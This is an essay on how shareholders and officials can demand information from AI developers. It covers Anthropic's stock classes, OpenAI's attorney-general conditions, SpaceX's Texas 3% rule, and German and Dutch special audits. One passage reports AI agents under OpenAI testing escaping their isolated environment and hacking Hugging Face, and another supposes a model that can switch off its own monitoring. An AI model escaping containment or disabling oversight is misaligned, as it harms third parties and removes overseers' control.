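Shareholders who lose faith in a board can normally also vote it out, but Anthropic's share structure mostly removes that option. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Holders | Vote | Share of profits | Counts towards $2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One per share | Yes | Yes |
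| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires one | Yes | Probably, since it generally converts to Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No | No evident market value |
| F | A company the seven co-founders organised | 50.1% of the general vote | No | No evident market value |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No | No evident market value |

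Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report, explains how the board's seven seats are filled. The trust elects three directors outright, and the general vote, in which the founders have 50.1%, elects another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but seating or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. Even if all the Class A shareholders outside the founders' company voted together, they could not elect a director.

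The trust is meant to represent the public. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, and in principle they can remove directors who neglect safety without suing anyone or proving anything. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the trustees do not control everyday decisions and may not be able to remove a majority of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the documents to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

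If the lawsuit led to an order to rebalance, the same board would make the new decision. A court can require directors to inform themselves properly before deciding again, but it is unlikely to replace them or choose between safety and revenue for them. *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns its governance structure may make it hard for voting shareholders to replace directors and managers.

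### Why weak enforcement might protect the mission

Defenders of the PBC form see directors' freedom from lawsuits as its main attraction. Michael Dorff, who heads a business law institute at UCLA, told Head Topics that the structure lets sincere companies pursue a mission "without fear of being sued". Gadinis cites Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter as an example. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, he offered so much money that refusing would have breached their duties to shareholders. A PBC's directors could have weighed considerations other than the price.

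The low threshold strengthens the argument. Section 367 lets stockholders sue regardless of whose interests they have in mind. Someone with $2 million of Anthropic stock can sue the board for neglecting safety or for being too cautious and costing stockholders money. Most people who own that much stock presumably bought it for the return. If courts examined the balance closely, suits over lost returns might well outnumber suits over safety, and a board that delayed a dangerous model would be vulnerable.

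This is a good reason for courts not to second-guess how a board weighs safety against profit, but a much weaker reason for keeping the facts from outsiders. A board could keep its full discretion and still be required to let an independent expert check whether it received accurate test results. Delaware law protects the discretion without requiring the check, so the public has to rely on the directors' judgment. Directors can use the same discretion to hold a model back for the public's sake or to release it under pressure from competitors.

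Investors are divided for similar reasons. Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, told Head Topics that a PBC could in theory strike the right balance between safety and growth because it may put its mission first. But he objected that Anthropic's version leaves power with seven founders and gives the public no way to hold the company accountable through shareholder activism. Shareholders' ability to sue under the $2 million test partly addresses his complaint, but probably not enough to change his mind.

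Even a willing judge would struggle to say what the mission requires. Jill Fisch, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Head Topics that the meaning of socially responsible AI is "really contestable" at present. A charter could reduce the difficulty with specific commitments, such as a bar on releasing a model before its safety tests are complete, but neither company's stated benefit is nearly that specific.

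### What the attorneys general obtained from OpenAI

State officials need no shares to hold OpenAI to its mission. OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise how charities use their assets. Two of them therefore had leverage when OpenAI wanted to restructure in October 2025: Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it is based. Both let the restructuring proceed on conditions. Those that bear most on information and oversight were:

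- The directors of the business must consider only the mission on safety and security, a rule that now appears in its charter.
- The nonprofit's safety and security committee oversees how the business develops and releases models, and it can order safeguards or halt a release.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the board of the business but may attend its meetings, and receives the safety information its directors get.
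- OpenAI must give advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The third condition gives the chair better access to safety information than a shareholder can get through the courts. The chair doesn't have to show a credible basis for suspicion or wait for a trial, and can see a warning the board received and ignored, which a shareholder might not be able to get under Section 220. But the chair belongs to OpenAI's own nonprofit, so this is internal oversight rather than an external audit, and someone inside the organisation still has to pass the warning up to the board.

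A year later, on 16 November 2026, Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the business. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

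Bonta's complaint accuses OpenAI of obstructing the inquiry. It says the company responded to the subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Bonta's office also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. No court has tested these allegations. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, and would continue to share information with Bonta's office. He added that the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had found.

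The reported claims are that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta could have brought both claims and sent the subpoena without the 2025 agreement. The suit is therefore better evidence of what an attorney general's ordinary powers can do than of whether the conditions work. The conditions had not prevented the escape, and a year after they took effect the state was still struggling to get an account of what had gone wrong.

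Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from risky practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments, and that he is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count differently, for instance by the number of people the company misled, but the order would be more likely than the penalties to change how OpenAI tests its models.

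An attorney general has advantages over shareholders who together hold $2 million in stock. Bonta could demand documents before he sued, he did not have to show that the directors were uninformed or conflicted, and he could act for people who own no stock. But nobody can make him investigate, and his successor may have other priorities. Anthropic never had a charitable parent to restructure, so no attorney general has had the same opportunity to impose conditions on it. California could still subpoena the company or enforce its consumer protection law against it.

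## SpaceX and xAI: the 3% test under Texas law

SpaceX shareholders need at least 3% of the company's shares to bring a derivative suit, a stake worth about $53 billion at the price of its public offering in June 2026. Because SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, the rule also protects the directors who oversee Grok, xAI's AI models. Texas law permits the 3% test and, unlike Delaware's rule for public benefit corporations, does not let shareholders qualify by holding $2 million in stock instead.

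SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Sen, Kerber and McGee report for Reuters that Elon Musk abandoned Delaware after a judge there ruled against his $56 billion pay package at Tesla. They describe the Texas rules SpaceX now relies on as largely untested.

### What SB 29 allows

In May 2025, Texas legislators passed SB 29, *Relating to the formation, governance, and internal management of domestic entities*, by 30 votes to 1 in the Senate and 109 to 7 in the House. The act lets a company's charter or bylaws require shareholders to own a minimum stake, of up to 3% of outstanding shares, to bring a derivative suit. This option is open to any company with common shares on a national exchange, and to an unlisted company with at least 500 shareholders that opts in to another part of the act. Tesla (2025) adopted the full 3% on 15 May 2025, and SpaceX's *Amended and Restated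 Bylaws of Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2026) set the same threshold.

The act defines "shareholder" to include two or more holders who act together on a derivative suit, even under an informal understanding, so ten funds with 0.3% each could together meet the 3% test. Neither the act nor the bylaws set a holding period for the 3%. The claimant must have the full stake on the day the suit begins, which raises the question of whether borrowed shares count. The claimant must also have owned some stock when the alleged wrong occurred. A fund with a small holding on the day xAI released a dangerous model could therefore buy the rest before suing. The act doesn't specify whether every member of a group must have been a shareholder when the alleged wrong occurred.

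Shareholders who reach 3% still face a harder case than they would in Delaware. SB 29 presumes that the directors of a listed company acted in good faith, on an informed basis, in the company's interests and within the law. Plaintiffs must rebut at least one of these presumptions and then prove a breach of duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. The best argument at Anthropic, that directors approved a release without learning the test results, would probably fail at SpaceX unless the directors had deliberately avoided learning them.

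SB 29 also weakens the incentive to sue for information. A Texas court can order a company to pay the plaintiff's expenses if a derivative suit substantially benefited the company. Under the act, extra disclosures to shareholders do not count as a substantial benefit, however important they are. Lawyers whose suit only forced SpaceX to reveal a hidden safety failure could not recover their costs this way.

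### Inspecting records in Texas

Inspecting SpaceX's records takes a much smaller stake. Under Section 21.218 of the Texas Business Organizations Code, which SB 29 amended, a shareholder must have a proper purpose and must either have held shares for six months or own 5% of them. A single share is therefore enough after six months. Hardly anyone would use the 5% alternative, because that stake would have cost about $88 billion at the offer price. Someone who bought a share at the June listing can send a demand in December 2026, while a shareholder in a Delaware company could have sent one the day after buying.

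The Texas right is broader than Delaware's in one respect, because it is not limited to a closed list of records. It covers minutes, accounts and "other records" reasonably related to the shareholder's purpose. Under Delaware law, the holder of one Anthropic share would struggle to obtain test results that never reached the board. At SpaceX, a written test report might qualify as one of these records, although the company could object that the report belonged to a subsidiary.

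SB 29 narrowed the right by excluding emails, text messages and social media posts unless the message itself puts a company action into effect. Shareholders might be able to inspect an email in which the directors approve a release, but they could not inspect an engineer's email warning against it.

The act also lets a listed company refuse a demand that it reasonably believes is connected with a lawsuit. This covers a derivative suit that the shareholder has brought or is expected to bring, and any other civil case between the shareholder and the company. Delaware shareholders routinely inspect records to decide whether they have grounds to sue, but in Texas the company can refuse a demand made for that purpose. The shareholder can still ask a court to order inspection, or seek documents through discovery once a suit is under way.

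The 3% test may accidentally help small shareholders get records. The owner of one share cannot bring a derivative suit alone, so SpaceX would struggle to refuse a request on the grounds that it expected one. It could more easily refuse a pension fund that was trying to assemble a 3% group. Together, the two rules tend to favour people who could do little with the records in court.

Before the merger, xAI was a Nevada corporation, and its smaller investors had weaker rights to its accounts. Section 78.257 of the Nevada Revised Statutes reserves the right to inspect and audit a company's financial records for holders of at least 15% of its shares, or someone they authorise. This right covers the company's finances, not how its models behave. Companies that send their shareholders detailed annual accounts are exempt.

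### Who owns 3% of SpaceX

Published estimates of the cost of a 3% stake differ because they use different valuations. The figure of about $37 billion comes from a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 3% of which is $37.5 billion. Deminor's *How SpaceX's IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders* uses a valuation of $1.77 trillion at the offering, which gives $53 billion. Deminor finances lawsuits and would gain if shareholders could sue more easily, but its arithmetic is correct. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the offering, lists about 13.08 billion shares after the sale and an expected price of $135 per share. Multiplying the two gives $1.77 trillion, and 3% of the shares is about 392 million.

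The share total includes 1.3 billion restricted shares from Musk's pay, which he will keep only if he meets performance targets and other conditions. They raise the 3% threshold by 39 million shares, or about $5.3 billion at the offer price.

Musk qualifies, with roughly 46% of the shares. The prospectus's ownership table shows only one other holder above 3%, Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director. He runs the Valor investment funds, which hold 503 million shares, or about 3.8%, although he disclaims ownership of them beyond his own financial interest. He is unlikely to sue, since he sits on the board he would be suing.

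The table covers directors, senior executives and anyone with more than 5% of a class of voting stock. An outside investor with 392 million of the ordinary Class A shares would own 5.3% of that class and should appear in the table, but no such investor does. The prospectus also lists Google as an existing SpaceX investor, but the table gives no figure for its stake. Google makes AI models that compete with Grok, so a suit by Google would raise the same worries about a rival's motives as an inspection demand would.

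Outsiders would probably have to form a group holding about 6% of all the shares that Musk and Valor do not own. New investors could hardly have done this at the listing, because they would have needed to buy 71% of the roughly 556 million shares SpaceX offered. More stock becomes available as early investors' agreements not to sell expire, but about 60% of the shares are subject to restrictions that last more than a year. Ten institutions could reach the threshold with $5.3 billion of stock each.

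The merger itself made xAI's managers harder to challenge because a percentage test applies to the whole company. Someone who cares only about Grok must also pay for a share of the rockets and satellites. If, for illustration, the AI business made up a fifth of SpaceX's value, 3% of SpaceX would cost as much as 15% of the AI business alone. Any developer could make a percentage test more expensive to meet by becoming part of a larger company.

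### The Southwest Airlines ruling

The first important test of a Texas 3% bylaw involved Southwest Airlines. The airline dropped its "Bags Fly Free" policy after a campaign by Elliott Investment Management, an activist investor. Vladimir Gusinsky, who owned 100 shares, accused the directors of breaching their duties. According to Berman Tabacco's *Texas Court Enforces New Ownership Threshold for Shareholder Derivative Suits*, he sent the board a demand letter, Southwest then amended its bylaws to require 3% ownership for derivative suits, and he sued after that. The Texas Lawbook dates the suit to July 2025.

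Judge Ed Kinkeade of the federal district court in northern Texas dismissed the case on 17 March 2026. According to Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Enforces Texas SB 29 To Bar Derivative Suits* (2026), Southwest had about 491 million shares, so the threshold would be nearly 15 million. Sidley, another law firm, puts it at about 17 million. Gusinsky held far fewer shares than either figure, so he challenged the rule itself.

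Jones Day's *Federal Court Upholds Texas's Stock Ownership Threshold for Shareholder Derivative Claims* (2026) summarises his arguments and the answers to them.

| Gusinsky's argument | Kinkeade's answer |
|---|---|
| His demand letter came before SB 29 and the bylaw | A letter does not begin a derivative suit, and he filed the suit too late |
| The directors breached their duties by adopting the bylaw | That claim is also derivative, so he needed 3% to bring it |
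| SB 29 violates the Texas constitution's guarantee of open courts and its ban on retroactive laws | It violates neither |
| The bylaw broke the company's contract with its shareholders | Shareholders knew that the board could amend the bylaws |

Texas law generally requires shareholders to send a demand and wait before they sue. During the wait, a board that has no ownership threshold could adopt one. Under the first answer, a shareholder who privately warns another Texas AI developer about a safety failure could therefore lose the right to sue before the waiting period ends.

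The second answer is circular. Gusinsky argued that the directors had adopted the bylaw to entrench themselves. If they had, the bylaw would still have protected them from anyone with less than 3%. On this reasoning, a small shareholder cannot challenge a threshold as a breach of duty, even if the board adopted it for a bad reason.

SpaceX's position is stronger than Southwest's was, because its threshold was in place when the public first bought shares, so new investors can't complain that the rules changed after they had invested. But Kinkeade is a trial judge, so his decision does not bind other judges. Texas's state courts have final authority on the Texas constitution, and SpaceX's bylaws send shareholder disputes to a state court first.

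### The route through the courts

SpaceX's bylaws assign disputes with shareholders to the Texas Business Court, a specialist state court, and waive the right to a jury. If a final judgment holds that the Business Court cannot hear a case, the case goes to arbitration in Houston under International Chamber of Commerce rules. If arbitration proves unenforceable, the case goes to the federal court in Houston or, failing that, to the state courts of Harris County.

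The arbitration step would matter most for claims that SpaceX misled investors about its models. Only federal courts can hear claims under the Securities Exchange Act, the main federal law against misleading shareholders. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* explains that such claims therefore cannot stay in the Business Court. Sen and colleagues report that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, did not allow companies to require arbitration until September 2025.

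The bylaws also ban class actions at every stage. In a class action, one investor can sue on behalf of thousands who suffered the same loss, with no minimum stake. Without it, a person who lost $4,000 on SpaceX shares would have to sue alone, and the lawyer would probably cost more than the loss. The D&O Diary reports that law professor Ann Lipton thinks the terms together may sharply reduce shareholders' practical ability to bring collective claims. The bylaws expressly permit a group to bring a derivative suit, but the group needs a combined stake of 3%.

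Some of the arbitration terms are milder than critics suggest. The June bylaws let a court overturn an award that contains a reversible legal error, although a critic had told Fortune (2026) in May that arbitration would eliminate appellate review. SpaceX also pays the arbitrators' fees in ordinary cases. If shareholders bring more than three claims over similar conduct within three years, the arbitrators pause all but the first, and the shareholders must pay half the fees. Bloomberg Government notes that the first result does not bind the other claimants.

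Secrecy is the more serious problem for outsiders who want information. If either side asks a court to confirm or overturn an arbitration award, both must file their papers under seal as far as the law allows. The public might never see the evidence of a concealed safety failure, even if shareholders won an arbitration over it.

### Putting an AI proposal to a vote

Shareholders can also ask for a safety report or an external audit by proposing it at the annual meeting. The federal rule on such proposals, Rule 14a-8, requires a listed company to include an eligible shareholder's proposal in the voting papers it sends to everyone. The threshold falls the longer the shareholder has owned the stock:

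- $25,000 of shares for at least one year
- $15,000 for at least two years
- $2,000 for at least three years

Shareholders cannot combine their holdings to meet these amounts. The rule also lets a company drop a repeated proposal that won less than 5% of the votes if shareholders have voted on it once in the past five years, less than 15% after two votes, or less than 25% after three or more.

In November 2025, SEC staff announced that until the end of September 2026 they would stop giving their view on most company requests to leave out shareholder proposals under the rule. Companies therefore had more freedom to decide which proposals to leave out, but a shareholder whose proposal was left out could sue.

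Texas has a separate law on shareholder proposals that listed companies can choose to adopt, and SpaceX has. To submit a proposal, a shareholder or group must hold either $1 million of voting shares or 3% of them, for six months before the meeting and until it ends. At $135 a share, $1 million is 7,408 shares. That is 500 times the lowest federal amount and 40 times the highest, but 40 people with $25,000 each could pool their shares to reach it.

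| Power at SpaceX | Minimum stake | Cost at $135 a share | Holding period | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect records | One share | $135 | Six months | Not needed |
| Inspect records without waiting | 5% | About $88 billion | None | Not specified |
| Bring a derivative suit | 3% | About $53 billion | None, but the claimant must have owned stock when the wrong occurred | Yes |
| Propose a vote | $1 million or 3% | $1 million | Six months before the meeting | Yes |

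SpaceX applies the Texas test even to proposals made under Rule 14a-8. Someone who has held $2,000 of stock for three years satisfies the federal rule but not the bylaws. Shareholders may well ask a court whether a company can use state law to narrow a federal right.

The procedure is also demanding. Only a registered shareholder can submit a proposal, so people who hold stock through a broker need the registered holder to submit it for them. The proposer must also solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes, which is expensive at most companies. Musk controls 82.4% of the votes at SpaceX, so nobody can reach 67% without soliciting him, and on a literal reading soliciting him alone would be enough. Musk is exempt from the notice procedures.

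His votes also decide the result. At two other companies, requests for AI reports failed but won enough votes to put some pressure on a board. At Microsoft in December 2023, about a fifth of the votes supported a proposal by Arjuna Capital, an investment firm, for a report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. At Apple in February 2024, more than a third supported a request by the AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, for a report on the company's use of AI. Neither proposal asked for an external audit.

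A similar proposal at SpaceX could win at most 17.6% of the vote if Musk opposed it, even if every other shareholder supported it. That is below the 25% that Rule 14a-8 eventually requires, so after three votes SpaceX could leave the proposal out of its proxy materials. The first vote would have to wait until the 2027 annual meeting, because the bylaws treat the 2026 meeting as held on 19 June. If the 2027 meeting is around the same date, most proposals must arrive between 19 February and 21 March.

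### Nuisance suits and captive investors

Supporters of SB 29 argue that Delaware had become too expensive and unpredictable for business. The Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) quotes the bill's sponsor as saying that recent shifts there had "raised costs and risks". Foley & Lardner's *Gusinsky v. Reynolds and What SB 29 Means for Texas Corporate Law* notes that Kinkeade held the public interest behind the act to be strong. Southwest told The Texas Lawbook that the act provides greater certainty. A threshold also lets a judge dismiss a nuisance suit by checking how many shares the plaintiffs own.

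Gusinsky's suit is a good example of what they have in mind, since charging for luggage is an ordinary business decision. But SB 29's other defences would probably have defeated him. He would have had to prove fraud or something comparably serious, and a company can also ask a court to confirm that the directors reviewing a complaint are independent. Weak cases would still cost money until a judge dismissed them, so the 3% test saves some money. But it mainly affects shareholders who have real evidence of misconduct and too little stock to meet the test. A fixed minimum holding of a few million dollars would screen out a holder of 100 shares without excluding nearly every institution in the market.

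SpaceX's defenders can also point out that it disclosed these terms before selling shares to the public, so investors who dislike them can refuse to buy or insist on a lower price. *Why SpaceX's S-1 Is the Century's Most Important Corporate Document*, from the partisan newsletter amuse on X, denies that the terms entrench management. The disclosure argument is a reasonable answer to someone who chose the stock, but a weaker one to a saver whose index fund must buy whatever joins the index. It doesn't answer people outside the company, who get no discount for the risk that its models might harm them.

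The pension funds object that even very large investors lose their power to hold the board to account. In a letter described by Fortune, New York and California pension officials criticised the 3% rule and the "procedural hurdles" to shareholder proposals. A fund with $5 billion of SpaceX stock would have less than a tenth of the holding it needed to sue. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association that includes many pension funds, also wrote to SpaceX before the listing, restating its principle that investors' votes should be proportional to their holdings (CII, 2026).

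Their complaint is stronger because the terms reinforce one another. Shareholders who cannot either sue or replace the directors usually still have the other option. At SpaceX, Musk's votes prevent other shareholders from replacing the directors, and the 3% test prevents almost all of them from bringing a derivative suit. SpaceX warns in its prospectus that misuse of its AI models could bring regulatory scrutiny, legal liability and damage to its reputation. If the board ignored that risk, Musk and another director's funds would be the only holders shown in the prospectus who could bring a derivative suit alone.

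## Special audits on a minority's request: Germany and the Netherlands

In Germany and the Netherlands, a minority of shareholders can ask a court to appoint an independent examiner to investigate their company. This is the closest thing in company law to an audit on demand, and it goes further than shareholders' rights in Delaware and Texas to inspect records, sue or propose a vote. Neither country's law gives anyone a right to audit Anthropic, OpenAI or SpaceX, which are American companies. Legislators also didn't design either procedure with AI in mind.

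### Getting a German court to appoint an auditor

Under Section 142 of Germany's Stock Corporation Act, shareholders must first ask the general meeting to appoint a special auditor, which takes a simple majority of the votes cast. If the meeting refuses, holders of 1% of the share capital, or of €100,000 of it, can petition a court, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026). Several holders can combine their shares. Under the English text in LawEuro's *Special audit. Assertion of claims to compensation*, petitioners must also prove that they have owned the shares for at least three months before the meeting, and they must keep them until the court decides.

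A controlling shareholder can defeat the motion for a special audit, but that defeat allows the minority to go to court. If German law covered Anthropic, the founders could use their 50.1% of the general vote to reject an audit, but they could not stop the minority from then petitioning the court.

The petitioners need evidence as well as shares. According to Rödl & Partner (2026), the court must appoint an auditor if it is satisfied that facts support a suspicion of dishonesty, or of gross breaches of the law or the company's articles, within the past five years. Unlike Delaware's test, which concerns the shareholder's purpose, the German test is mainly about what the company may have done.

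Shareholders worried about an AI model might find this harder than reaching the minimum stake. Suppose again that a developer released a model that could switch off its own monitoring software. If no law forbade the release, the petitioners would have to argue that the directors' carelessness was itself a gross breach of their duties. Their case would be stronger if the directors had hidden this ability from a regulator.

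A company might prefer to pay the petitioners to drop their request. In LawEuro's text, Section 149 of the Act applies to any agreement made to avoid a special audit, so a listed company must publish the agreement.

### The auditor's powers, the bill and the secrets

The court chooses the auditor. Section 143 calls for someone trained in accounting, unless the subject requires other knowledge. If the general meeting approves an audit and chooses the auditor itself, holders of 1% or €100,000 can ask the court to replace an auditor who is biased or lacks the expertise.

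German listed companies have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which oversees it. Section 145 lets the auditor examine the company's books, records and assets, and demand explanations from members of both boards. In *1 BvR 2754/17* (2017), Germany's constitutional court (the Bundesverfassungsgericht) noted that the auditor cannot see documents that have no direct or indirect connection to the subject. Forcing an answer can be slow. In *Auskunftsrecht des Sonderprüfers aus § 145 Abs. 2 AktG* (2019), a Munich court (LG München I) held that an auditor could not use an interim injunction to make a supervisory board member provide information.

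The company pays for the audit. Under Section 146, petitioners have to reimburse it only if they obtained the appointment by making false statements, either deliberately or through gross negligence. A holder of 1% therefore bears about 1% of the cost, through the value of its shares. The minimum stake gives petitioners little financial reason to avoid frivolous audits, so the main protection against them is the requirement to show grounds for suspicion.

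The petitioners do not see the company's files. The auditor, who has a duty of confidentiality, writes a report that goes on the public commercial register. The management board can ask a court to let the auditor omit certain facts if the company's interests outweigh disclosure. But the auditor must include any fact indispensable for showing dishonesty or a gross breach, even if publishing it would badly hurt the company. The Oberlandesgericht Bremen, a regional appeal court, found that legislators meant this redaction procedure only for audits that a court orders at a minority's request.

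This arrangement deals with rich rivals better than a minimum stake does. If Amazon could petition for an audit of Anthropic, it would receive the same public report as everyone else.

### Why €100,000 can cost millions

The €100,000 refers to the shares' nominal value, which is the part of the company's formal share capital they represent and need not be related to their market price. In the English translation of the Act that juris publishes, a par-value share must have a nominal value of at least €1. If €1 shares trade at €200, a stake of €100,000 in nominal capital costs €20 million.

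Let V be the company's market value and N its total nominal capital. The cost of qualifying is

V × min(1%, €100,000 / N).

The €100,000 threshold works like a percentage test, even though it is stated as a fixed amount, because the cost of meeting it doubles whenever the share price doubles. The percentage depends on the company's nominal capital. The table shows the cost at a hypothetical company worth €1 trillion.

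| Nominal capital | Share of the company needed | Cost of qualifying |
|---|---|---|
| €10 million or less | 1% | €10 billion |
| €100 million | 0.1% | €1 billion |
| €1 billion | 0.01% | €100 million |
| €10 billion | 0.001% | €10 million |

A small nominal capital therefore makes it harder for minority shareholders to get a company audited. If each of Anthropic's 13.3 billion shares had a nominal value of €1, a German-style petition would require 100,000 shares, which cost $8.3 million at the offer price. If the company's total nominal capital were €10 million instead, the petition would require 1% of the shares, worth about $11 billion.

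Until 2005 the minimum was ten times as high, at 10% or €1 million of the share capital. The stated aim of the UMAG, the reform that lowered it, was to strengthen investor protection and corporate integrity (Lochner 2021, *Die Aktionärsklage gemäß § 148 AktG*). Before the reform, holders of 10%, or of 5% if they had strong suspicions, could also have a representative pursue the company's claims. Shareholders hardly ever used this related right, which suggests the old thresholds were too high to be useful. Good figures on how many shareholders petitioned for special audits before and after 2005 are hard to find, so the effect of the lower threshold is uncertain.

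### The Volkswagen case

In September 2015, American regulators accused Volkswagen of using software to cheat emissions tests. Volkswagen had fitted about eleven million vehicles worldwide with the type of engine involved. Three American funds wanted a special auditor to establish whether members of Volkswagen's two boards had breached their duties and whether the company had lost money as a result. DW's *VW moves against emissions auditor* (2017) reports that one question was whether Volkswagen's bosses had withheld information that would have moved the share price.

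They needed a stake of only €100,000 in nominal capital, less than 0.01% of Volkswagen's total of about €1.3 billion. The chronology comes mainly from *Beschluss vom 23. Juni 2026* (2026), a decision of the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 June 2016 | A majority at the general meeting rejects a special audit |
| 23 June 2017 | The regional court in Hanover rejects the funds' petition |
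| 8 November 2017 | The appeal court in Celle orders the audit |
| 28 April 2020 | The Celle court appoints a second auditor, because the first declined |
| 21 September 2022 | The constitutional court annuls both Celle orders |
| 27 November 2024 | The Celle court rejects the funds' request |

The 2017 order covered conduct on or after 22 June 2006, exactly ten years before the vote. That is twice the five-year period in Section 142, presumably because the judges in Celle treated the affair as one continuing event.

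Volkswagen could not bring an ordinary appeal against the order, so it complained to the constitutional court and asked the court to suspend the audit until it ruled. Volkswagen argued that investors were already claiming about €9 billion and would hold out for better settlements while they waited for the auditor's report. It also feared that documents shown to the auditor would lose legal privilege, which keeps a client's communications with lawyers out of American lawsuits. Volkswagen's own investigation had already cost several hundred million euros, and the company expected the auditor to need months or even years.

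The judges refused to suspend the audit. They said the harm usually associated with a special audit comes from the suspicion of misconduct, not from the audit itself, and that Volkswagen had not shown why the expense would be serious for a company of its size. Nor had Volkswagen properly explained how the documents would lose their privilege if an auditor read them. A trillion-dollar AI developer would have similar trouble showing that the expense of an audit was serious.

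But the funds still had no auditor at work. The first one declined the appointment, and replacing him took until April 2020. Volkswagen then sued to stop his successor from working until he gave better proof of his independence. Volkswagen lost in the summer of 2022, but the constitutional court annulled both Celle orders that September. The Celle court had to reconsider the case and, according to Volkswagen's *Annual Report 2023*, ordered extensive evidence. The court finally rejected the funds' request more than eight years after the vote.

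Volkswagen's *Annual Report 2024* says that the funds have appealed and that a court in Hanover has resumed work on a second petition for an audit. In its June 2026 account of the case, the Bundesgerichtshof mentions no new appointment.

The second auditor had worked on the case for up to two and a half years and asked for €576,318.67 in fees and expenses. The Celle court refused because the annulment meant he had never been validly appointed. The Bundesgerichtshof held that the statute allowed no further appeal on the fee, but left open whether he could claim the money on other grounds in a separate case. An auditor who accepts an appointment that the company is still contesting therefore risks not being paid.

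Meanwhile, Volkswagen's shareholders had to make decisions that an auditor's report could have informed. In July 2021 they approved a settlement under which the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, would pay €11.2 million over a scandal that had cost the company more than €30 billion. According to Bloomberg Law's *VW Loses Top Court Case Over Diesel Deal With Ex-CEO* (2025), the Bundesgerichtshof later ruled that this approval may be void because Volkswagen had not let shareholders ask about the assets of Winterkorn and another former board member. In the same ruling, *Urteil vom 30. September 2025* (2025), the court annulled shareholders' approval of a related settlement with insurers.

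The low threshold gave the funds access to a court, but it did not speed up the proceedings. A company that can delay an audit for eight years gets most of what it would gain by winning. Volkswagen's defenders could say that the appeals worked as they should, since the Celle court eventually decided against a special audit. Prosecutors were also investigating, so establishing the facts did not depend on one auditor.

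### The Dutch inquiry

The Dutch procedure has two phases. In the first, the Enterprise Chamber, a specialist division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, decides whether to order an inquiry into a company's policy and conduct, and appoints the investigators. In the second, it decides whether their report shows mismanagement and what to do about it. Petitioners must put their objections to the management board in writing before they apply, as Law & More's *Inquiry proceedings (Enterprise Chamber)* explains. They must then show well-founded reasons to doubt the company's policy or conduct. This test is broader than the German one, because a policy can be unsound without being dishonest or grossly unlawful.

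The minimum stake depends on the size of the company's nominal capital and on whether it is listed, according to Hogan Lovells.

| Company | Minimum stake |
|---|---|
| Nominal capital of €22.5 million or less | 10%, or €225,000 of nominal capital |
| Nominal capital above €22.5 million, unlisted | 1% |
| Nominal capital above €22.5 million, listed | 1%, or shares with a market value of €20 million |

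Before a reform that took effect in 2013, the first row applied to every company. Mondaq's *Rules on inquiry proceedings to be amended* predicted that the change would make inquiries harder to obtain at larger companies. It gave the example of a company with €250 million of capital, where the minimum rose from €225,000 of nominal capital to €2.5 million. If that company were listed and worth €10 billion, the market value of the shares needed to qualify would have risen from €9 million to €20 million.

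The €20 million threshold is a true fixed-amount test because it refers to market value. At a listed company worth €1 trillion, €20 million is 0.002% of the shares. But a company of the same value with only €10 million of nominal capital would fall under the first row, where the required €225,000 of nominal capital would cost €22.5 billion. The rule measures a company's size by its nominal capital, which is a poor guide to the size of an AI developer.

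The Chamber checks the stake when the petitioners file and again when it decides, in practice on the date of the hearing, as AMS Advocaten's *Access to the inquiry procedure* notes. For the €20 million threshold, the law uses the closing price on the last trading day before filing, so a later fall in the share price does not matter. But a group that barely qualifies could lose its standing if a member sells shares before the hearing. Once the inquiry is under way, the original petitioners can ask for a finding of mismanagement even if their stake has shrunk, a rule that AMS Advocaten's *The second phase, mismanagement and final measures* describes as "once in, always in". Shareholders who qualified only as a group must make this request together.

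The company itself, a trade union, or the Advocate General acting on grounds of public interest can request an inquiry without holding any shares. So can anyone to whom the company has given the right in its articles or by agreement. A Dutch developer could therefore let a safety organisation request a court-supervised inquiry without selling it any stock. Reitsma (2015) reports in *Dutch inquiry proceedings into limited* that the Dutch Supreme Court has also extended the right to providers of risk capital who have their own economic interest in the company.

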